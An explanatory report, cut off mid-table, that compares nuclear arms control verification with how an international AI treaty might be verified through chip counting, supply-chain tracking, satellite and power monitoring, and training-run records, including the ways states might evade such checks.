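# Is nuclear arms control verification a good model for verifying AI treaties?

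## How is nuclear arms control verified, and how well has it worked?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are following its rules. A government that scraps its missiles or gives up the chance to build a bomb puts itself at risk if its rival doesn't do the same. If it has no way to check, it has a reason to cheat first. States have spent more than fifty years building inspections, satellites and sensor networks to check compliance with nuclear agreements. Some researchers now want to apply that experience to artificial intelligence.

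An AI treaty might limit the training of the most powerful models. During training, thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, adjust the model's numbers, or weights, until it performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or calculation, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A treaty could set a compute threshold above which its rules apply. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a few leading countries agreeing that any training run above such a threshold needs advance approval from an independent safety auditor. Each country would then want to know how the others were using their chips.

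There are two kinds of nuclear verification, and writers on AI often conflate them, as Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects a state's civilian nuclear industry to make sure that it isn't being used for weapons. Under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's compliance with limits they have both agreed to. IAEA inspectors at a reactor check whether any nuclear material has gone missing, whereas American officers at Russian missile bases counted weapons that both governments acknowledged were there.

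### Safeguards on civilian nuclear material

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member except five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system for checking that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards track material because getting fissile material (uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain a nuclear explosion) is harder than designing or assembling a bomb.

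Almost no bomb material occurs in nature ready to use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and a state has to raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium occurs only in traces, so a state has to breed it in a reactor and then separate it from the spent fuel. Both materials are radioactive, which lets detectors find them, and inspectors can pick up telltale particles by wiping a cloth over a surface. However, nuclear power uses the same technology, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can, after some rearranging, make bomb material.

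Verification starts with a declaration, a party's own report of the items, sites or activities that an agreement covers. The state lists its nuclear facilities and provides their designs, and operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves or stays. Inspectors then check these records and designs against the facility itself. They count and weigh containers, measure their radiation, send samples to laboratories and compare the rooms with the floor plan. Where material will stay in place for months, they attach tamper-indicating seals and install cameras. If the seals are unbroken and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on them instead of counting the material again. If the figures disagree, the inspection agency asks the state to explain, counts again or requests wider access.

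Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because detailed lies are easier to catch. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The agency later concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

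The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, rather than every missing gram. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency also aims for "timely detection", which means noticing the loss before the state could have turned the material into bomb parts. The glossary therefore includes estimates of how long that conversion takes alongside the amounts.

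| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes if natural) | 3–12 months |

Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The IAEA's November 2025 report on Iran confirms that the goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, which is longer than the glossary's estimate for metal. That estimate assumes the state has already built and rehearsed everything else. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, also criticizes the kilogram figures, noting that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number. Adopting the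 lower figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, according to Moore, which makes the choice of figure partly a budget decision.

Inspectors keep the work manageable by measuring only a sample. If a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty eight to get one significant quantity (8 kg). If inspectors measure *n* cans chosen at random, the chance that they miss all eight is roughly (1 − *n*/200)^8, so measuring 50 cans reduces it to about one in ten. Baker reports that the IAEA accepts a similar risk, with a standard of a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material at declared facilities. Reaching 99% in the 200-can store would take about 86 cans. A state could also take a little from many cans, so inspectors measure part of the sample with more precise instruments.

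Baker put the IAEA's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification for 2026, or 39% of the agency's operational regular budget. That is cheap for a worldwide system, but the system depends on members paying their contributions. In a 2026 statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of the regular contributions due for 2025, was still outstanding.

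### Missiles, warheads and test explosions

The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, in 1972, involved no inspectors because the Soviet Union feared espionage and refused them. Each side relied instead on national technical means, a state's own tools for monitoring others remotely, such as satellites, radar and seismic sensors. This worked tolerably well because missile silos are large and fixed in place.

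On-site inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, in force from 2011, extended inspections to long-range weapons. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and bases, with dimensions and locations, and kept it up to date. Each also allowed a fixed number of inspections a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty. Inspectors mostly counted and took measurements with a tape. Their hosts escorted them everywhere and covered the warheads. Under START I, a side could also ask the other to open the roofs of its mobile-missile shelters and leave the launchers in view of satellites.

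Under the INF Treaty, each side also monitored one of the other's factories around the clock. Soviet monitors lived beside a plant at Magna, Utah, and American monitors lived beside one at Votkinsk, Russia. They watched the gates but did not go inside. At Votkinsk, the Americans X-rayed outgoing loads to confirm that they held only a permitted type of missile, according to Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*. Glaser counts about 850 inspections under the INF Treaty, which eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, and more than 1,100 under START I. New START dropped the gate monitors, reportedly because they cost a lot and added little. None of these treaties had inspectors search for secret bases; countries used satellites and spies for that.

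Test bans depend on sensors. The 1963 ban covered only explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, after the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway, with about 300 stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. Analysts can locate an explosion from the vibrations, as seismologists locate an earthquake, or trace particles back to their source by running a model of the winds in reverse. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also visit a suspicious site if 30 of the 51 members of its executive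 council approved.

### The record

Baker's review of these systems' performance is fairly encouraging. In each class, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious violations. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT. The test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

Earlier and weaker systems did much worse. The standard safeguards agreement of the 1970s covered declared facilities and gave the IAEA little power to look elsewhere. Its negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would spot secret plants, that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle, and that governments would never tolerate wider access. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under such agreements without the IAEA noticing.

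Iraq came closest to a bomb. Its weapons programme ran partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors regularly visited, and the outside world learned how far it had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then began to use powers it already had but had not been using, such as swabbing surfaces for particles. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, which widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The protocol allows something close to a challenge inspection, which is an inspection demanded at a suspect site that the state never declared. Inspectors may ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, but a state that says it cannot provide access may offer a nearby location or another way to resolve the question.

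To decide where to request access, the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence services, which Baker judges irreplaceable. According to the agency's safeguards statement for 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force at the end of that year, and the agency could conclude for only 75 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use.

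The clean record of the strongest systems is less reassuring than it first seems, because there were very few attempts to cheat. A system that catches only half of cheats would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The Additional Protocol is nearly untested. Baker found no known case of a state under it trying to build or run a secret fuel plant, and only one state under it, Iran, that appeared to be pursuing a weapon. Inspectors did find uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from establishing what had happened there. Judging the best system in each class also involves some hindsight, since the best safeguards exist because the previous ones failed.

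We also cannot count cheating that went undetected. Baker replies that nuclear secrets tend to come out, because a bomb deters and impresses only if others know about it, and because new governments often expose what their predecessors hid. This argument is good for finished arsenals but weaker for programmes that stopped halfway. Some states may never have tried to build a bomb because they expected to be caught. That would be the system's greatest success, but we cannot tell from the record which states were deterred and which never wanted a bomb.

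### Detection and enforcement

Detecting a violation does not end it. The IAEA can report a state to its governing board and, through the board, to the UN Security Council. Member states then decide what to do, according to an IAEA guide to safeguards.

North Korea is the clearest case of verification detecting a violation that diplomacy then failed to stop. In its first inspections there, in the 1990s, the IAEA found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

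The INF Treaty collapsed in a similar way in 2019. The United States had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came mainly from national technical means, and Baker tentatively counts the episode as adequate detection. Russia made accusations of its own, and the treaty's joint commission could not settle them. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that governments should take such disputes to the commission early and quietly, before public accusations become fixed policy.

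A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, and that in November 2026 four Western governments were still pressing it to readmit them. Before the strikes, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026), and it has not told the IAEA how much survived or where it is. If the whole stockpile was enriched to 60%, it amounted to about ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check this kind of material every month.

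Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. In September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). Faulty verification does not explain the failure to extend New START. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries that China's build-up had left the US arsenal too small.

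## Can AI chips be counted and found as nuclear material is?

Uranium and plutonium give nuclear inspectors something physical to count. Most AI treaty proposals would have inspectors count AI chips, because developers need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients, leave much less to inspect.

### The argument from the nuclear record

Baker is cautiously optimistic that nuclear verification methods would work for AI, but considers only training that uses industrial quantities of specialised chips. Baker also assumes that these chips have an on-chip mechanism, a built-in feature that records, reports or limits what the chip does, such as an activity log that nobody can secretly edit. Baker reviews the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations, identifies secrecy, cost and a lack of precedents as the most likely to return,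 and asks whether states have ever solved problems as difficult as these.

States have disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants and missile bases, and have let cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs. Baker argues that if engineers can develop chip checks that don't expose code or data, the remaining secrecy worry is having foreign inspectors in the building, which states accepted in the nuclear case.

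Baker's cost estimate applies the sampling arithmetic used for the plutonium cans to chips. If a violation requires 10,000 of the world's 2.5 billion chips (a deliberately high total), inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the violation required 100,000 chips, examining about 58,000 would be enough. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in addition to seals, so the workloads are comparable. If the world had only 20 million chips, inspectors would need to examine only about 4,600 to detect the 10,000-chip violation with the same probability.

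That calculation works only for chips on the inspectors' register. By checking a sample of those chips, inspectors can discover that one has gone missing or that someone has tampered with it, but they can't find chips that nobody registered.

The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and took decades to reach undeclared sites. Baker therefore sets two conditions for optimism about AI, and calls them "tall orders". The first is that researchers develop hardware checks that are secure, private and affordable. The second is that governments set up a partial system early, with powers they can expand once there is political will.

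The argument also relies on reassuring examples from several nuclear systems, while an AI treaty might face all of their difficulties at once. Baker concedes that governments would probably not accept verification as costly for AI as they did for nuclear weapons.

### Why chips look countable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments could control compute, which it compares to uranium.

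Large concentrations of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By March 2026 the largest site had the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed and memory.

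Finally, very few companies can make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This is an advantage over the nuclear case, because uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across many more countries and companies.

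Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, so a treaty could cover most of the world's declared stock by dealing with these five companies.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Chips don't emit radiation, and Baker knows of no AI equivalent of the particles that reveal a centrifuge plant. An inspector who visits an empty hall can't swab the walls to learn whether it held 10,000 chips last month.

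Chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Companies buy them for search engines, advertising and scientific work, and gamers buy related chips for their computers. US export controls have mostly exempted gaming chips, but Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough to undermine the distinction. Baker's cost estimate assumes that a state couldn't get around the rules by buying enough consumer chips.

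The biggest difference from nuclear material is that model weights can be copied with almost no effort. Inspectors can keep a state's plutonium out of a bomb by locking it up, but locking up the chips that trained a model won't recover weights that may already be stored elsewhere. Governments have a poor record of containing this kind of information. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

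Supporters of chip controls reply that a model is useless without chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues say that serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, so a state that stole or secretly trained a model would still need a lot of hardware to use it widely. However, they estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. Chip controls could therefore stop a state from running enough copies of a forbidden model to act as a national workforce, but would do little against a small team that wanted one copy to help plan an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, many people can run copies on their own hardware.

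Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether for reasons like these. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of those lessons don't require the two technologies to be alike. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For chips, the comparison helps to separate checking declared stock, which looks manageable, from finding undeclared stock. Nuclear inspectors have to do both.

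### Searching for hidden data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, and how a state might evade each one.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it requires | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | No cooperation | Underground sites, heat pumped into water |
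| Whistleblowers | Insider knowledge | No cooperation | Secrecy, small teams |
| Energy monitoring | Heavy electricity use | No cooperation | A site inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Unexplained chip imports | No cooperation | Domestic or older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Large hardware purchases | No cooperation | Shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Chip numbers, identifiers, logs | Access | Hidden chips, doctored logs |
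| Chip factory inspections | Production capacity and chip design | Access | Hidden production |
| AI developer inspections | Code, records, staff concerns | Access | Hidden code, unregistered developers |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Changes to chips | False locations |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses | Changes to chips | Altered firmware, training split across sites |

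Wasil and colleagues expect these methods to make up for one another's weaknesses. A data centre under a mountain is hard to photograph, but its operators still have to buy chips, power them and stop staff from talking. The methods that need no cooperation are the most developed, because governments already use them for other purposes, but they are poor at detecting software violations and anything a government is determined to hide.

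Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of such a system into three parts: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips at hidden sites. They conclude that if a violation took fewer chips, the search for hidden chips would fail first, because its difficulty depends most on the size of the target.

A satellite search relies largely on spotting cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW, all of which turns into heat, and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building could cover as little as 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

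Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady 10-megawatt load shows up in the utility's records, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines produce similar loads. A 100-kilowatt load blends in with those of millions of commercial customers. A state could also keep the load out of the grid's records by generating the power on site.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, but the evidence for that figure is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest one it missed was 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. Some sites above 10 MW are also hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the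 company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that underwater data centres and training spread across many small sites would be hard to find with satellite and similar searches.

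### How much outsiders can already find

Epoch AI's public database gives some idea of how many AI chips can be found without spies or inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. (Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.) This claim appears to combine figures from different dates. The 15% seems to come from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites. By the end of March 2026, the located sites held 5.2 million of 20.2 million, or 26%, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*.

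The latest estimate is much higher. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

The remaining half isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and says that it may miss many below 100 MW. But its successes depend on owners who leave plenty of clues. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, found newly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. They also read the air-quality permits that American data centres need for their diesel generators, which a government hiding a data centre would not publish. Intelligence agencies would have better images and informants, but outsiders can't say how much those would add.

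Chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million to China as a group and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained part to around a million, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

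Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns 15.7 million chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases, rather than by tracking the chips to their destinations. It doesn't give the chips' locations, and its figures for China exclude smuggled chips. An inspector could use such estimates to question a declaration that looked too low, but would need serial numbers and delivery records to prove it false.

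### How better algorithms shrink the target

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, has a physical basis, and that amount will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today. But the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls as researchers find better methods.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that peak, performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, including the server around it, the site would draw 29 MW, well above the satellite limit.

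If the compute needed for the same ability halved every year, about 7,200 chips would be enough after two years, and the site would draw less than 10 MW. The treaty's threshold would have to fall to a quarter of its original level to keep covering that ability.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the requirement to fall but don't estimate how fast. Going from 29,000 chips to 10,000 takes about one and a half halvings. That is about 12 months if the requirement halves every eight months, 18 months if every year, and more than four and a half years if every three years.

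Even without better algorithms, a cheat could get below the limit today by training for a year on about 7,900 chips. Using an 8-bit number format could roughly halve the number of chips. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak in that format at nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and believes most leading developers use it for training. A cheat could also split the work between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several clusters of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres.

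How hard a treaty is to enforce therefore depends heavily on its threshold. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions above, a 100-day run takes about 290 chips at the bottom of that range and about 290,000 at the top. Satellites could help enforce the higher limit for some time, but they are already little use for the lower one. A treaty that only restrained the largest projects would be easier to enforce, since those projects are getting bigger and more visible. Keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach would get harder every year.

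### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors would not have to search for chips they had tracked continuously. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and many scattered sites may soon be able to train a model together.

Baker describes how to do this with methods borrowed largely from nuclear verification. Instruments on the chip-making machines would record how many chips a factory produced, and inspectors would compare that number with its purchases of materials. Monitors at the gates would check outgoing shipments, much as Americans once did at the Votkinsk missile plant. Each chip would have a unique identifier in a register, and cameras and GPS devices would track it to a declared data centre. Inspectors would later pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. They would also watch the destruction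 of old chips to make sure nobody secretly sold them.

A system that tracks each chip doesn't depend on spotting large buildings, so it loses less of its effectiveness as the compute needed for a violation falls. Stealing a smaller number of chips in transit would become more worthwhile, but each chip would still have a record. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories a distant problem because plants that can make leading AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly. If tracking failed, governments could in principle halt production at the few plants that make these chips.

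None of this covers chips already sold. Treaty monitors did not watch them leave the factory, and Wasil and colleagues note that they lack the built-in features a treaty might require. Governments could add equipment to these chips or phase them out, but would first have to know where they are. Each state would need to make an initial declaration of its chips, which inspectors would check against sales records and visits to data centres. The IAEA also checks each state's first declaration of nuclear material, and it found that North Korea's was false. Chip inspectors would have less physical evidence, though the small number of manufacturers should make sales records more useful.

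A million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents would be enough for more than thirty of the 29,000-chip training runs in the example, or nearly 140 of the 7,200-chip runs two years later. Waiting makes the opening count harder because the world's stock is growing. Epoch AI estimated it at about 15 million in its November 2025 report and 20.2 million in its March 2026 report. Once tracking began, the untracked chips would age and become a smaller share of the total, but better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

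## Can inspectors check what the chips did without learning secrets?

Inspectors can know where every chip is without knowing what it is doing, since the same hardware can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. To find out, they need evidence about the chips' code, data and weights, which developers and governments guard closely. Nuclear inspectors would face the same difficulty if a treaty required them to check warheads.

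### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the problem of inspecting something without learning its secrets. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that US-Russian agreements limited deployed weapons, which sit on missiles, submarines and bombers that inspectors can count. A treaty covering warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements could do that, but detailed measurements would also reveal the warhead's design.

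One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures an object, compares the result with agreed criteria and shows only pass or fail. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The system checked only that plutonium was present, above a minimum mass and with a suitable mix of isotopes. The United Kingdom and Norway began developing a simpler device in 2007, according to the Norwegian research foundation NORSAR (2012). But the host has to trust that the device won't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show a pass.

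*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a test that never records the secret. The test borrows from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector starts with a reference warhead already accepted as genuine and a test item that should match it. A machine fires neutrons through each object at a grid of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through.

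Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Suppose the total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through at one spot. The host loads that detector with 3,200. The inspector then sees a flat image with some random noise, which contains no information about the design. If someone has removed plutonium from the test item, the image is no longer flat.

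The host could try to load counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two grids and the inspector chooses at random which one goes behind which object. A cheating host has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, so five rounds give about a 97% chance of detection. Glaser (2015) rounds this to 95%. In simulations of an earlier version, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead.

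No treaty has used either an information barrier or the zero-knowledge method to authenticate warheads, so AI negotiators can borrow the ideas but have no experience of their use under a treaty to draw on. Davinroy interviewed Glaser and Goldston in 2015 for *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, when they had a five-year US government grant to develop prototypes. Goldston did not expect to test a deployed warhead in that time. Glaser worried most that the host would insist on using its own electronics, which are very hard for a visitor to authenticate. The team was therefore considering detectors without electronics, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles in a liquid.

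### Checking a training run from its records

Shavit proposed an AI counterpart in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google DeepMind. The plan has four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. This fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the weights. Changing the weights changes the code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the weights.
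2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including its data, code, settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run.
4. Inspectors re-run parts of the record. They start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training on the declared data and check that they arrive at the next copy. They do this on a cluster that both sides trust not to leak anything.

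Once inspectors trust the record, they can work out how much compute the run used and compare it with the treaty's threshold.

Inspectors can sample the logs much as they sample plutonium cans. If a fraction *f* of the logs is false and inspectors check *n* logs, the chance of finding at least one false one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of a large set false, 230 checks give a 90% chance, which is within the range the IAEA accepts for its most sensitive material. The number of checks is the same whether there are a million logs or a billion, but it rises as the share of false logs falls. If only 0.01% are false, inspectors need about 23,000 checks for the same chance. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false log they check. If they recognise only half, they need about 460 checks in the 1% case.

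Recognising a false log is harder. Repeating an AI calculation doesn't always give exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to allow some difference, which a cheat could try to exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists detecting data and code made to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem. The trusted cluster doesn't exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". If the owner can tamper with a chip's log, even a perfect match between the log and the developer's record doesn't show that the record is true.

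### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. Two of them use off-chip devices, which check a chip's activity from outside it.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but serious security problems remain |
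| Network taps (off-chip) | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors (off-chip) | Power meters and similar tools help estimate total compute, while inspectors re-run declared work | Needs research and probably trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start soon |
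| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Already in use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Countries will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research and testing make substantial progress. The three human layers need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. For example, the success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An AI treaty signed soon would therefore rely on the human layers, even though their chance of success is the hardest to calculate.

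All six are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They leave open which rules would make AI safer. Inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without knowing whether the resulting model was dangerous.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed verification methods in 2024 and found that most needed years of research. They suggest that physical access can often replace these methods. For example, a future chip might prove its location by how quickly it answered servers around the world. Inspectors could get similar assurance today by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras. This is close to what the IAEA does. The difficulty becomes political instead of technical, because governments have to let the inspectors in.

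Scher and other MIRI researchers took this further in a draft treaty in 2025. It would require states to gather their AI chips, including any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, into monitored sites. With fewer sites to visit, inspectors could watch each one more closely. The plan would also disrupt a lot of ordinary business, because 16 H100s is a small cluster.

### What a power meter can show

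Power meters are appealing because inspectors can attach their own to a data centre's supply cable without touching the chips, code or data. One 2026 study tested whether inspectors could tell from the readings that a site was training a model, and another tested whether they could tell how much computing it did.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the repeating pattern that training produces in a site's power use. In each training step, the chips draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with it. Inference is less regular because requests keep joining and leaving the queue.

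The team simulated five-minute readings from sites that mainly did either training or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background of both. Each test used 200 readings of each kind. The team's program followed the rhythm as it sped up or slowed down. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of the inference readings, it caught at least 96% of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide. A simpler program that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% after moderate drift. The meter has to measure at least twice a second, averaging each measurement over no more than half a second.

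A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a 1% false-alarm rate for each period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine a whole day's results into one decision, which raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate, although the most effective methods they tested also made training much more expensive. Some innocent work also has a regular cycle, so an alarm would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

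The main weakness is that all the readings were simulated. The training model draws on published measurements, but the team built the inference model themselves and had no real readings to check it against. The 96% figure needs confirming at a working data centre before anyone writes it into a treaty.

The second study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), uses real measurements and has a more discouraging result. The energy that Nvidia A100 chips used per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. The same meter reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

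They worked out the most computing an operator could hide, as a share of the chip's capacity, and how this maximum falls as inspectors learn or assume more. Each row below includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume, besides the power reading | Upper limit on hidden compute |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
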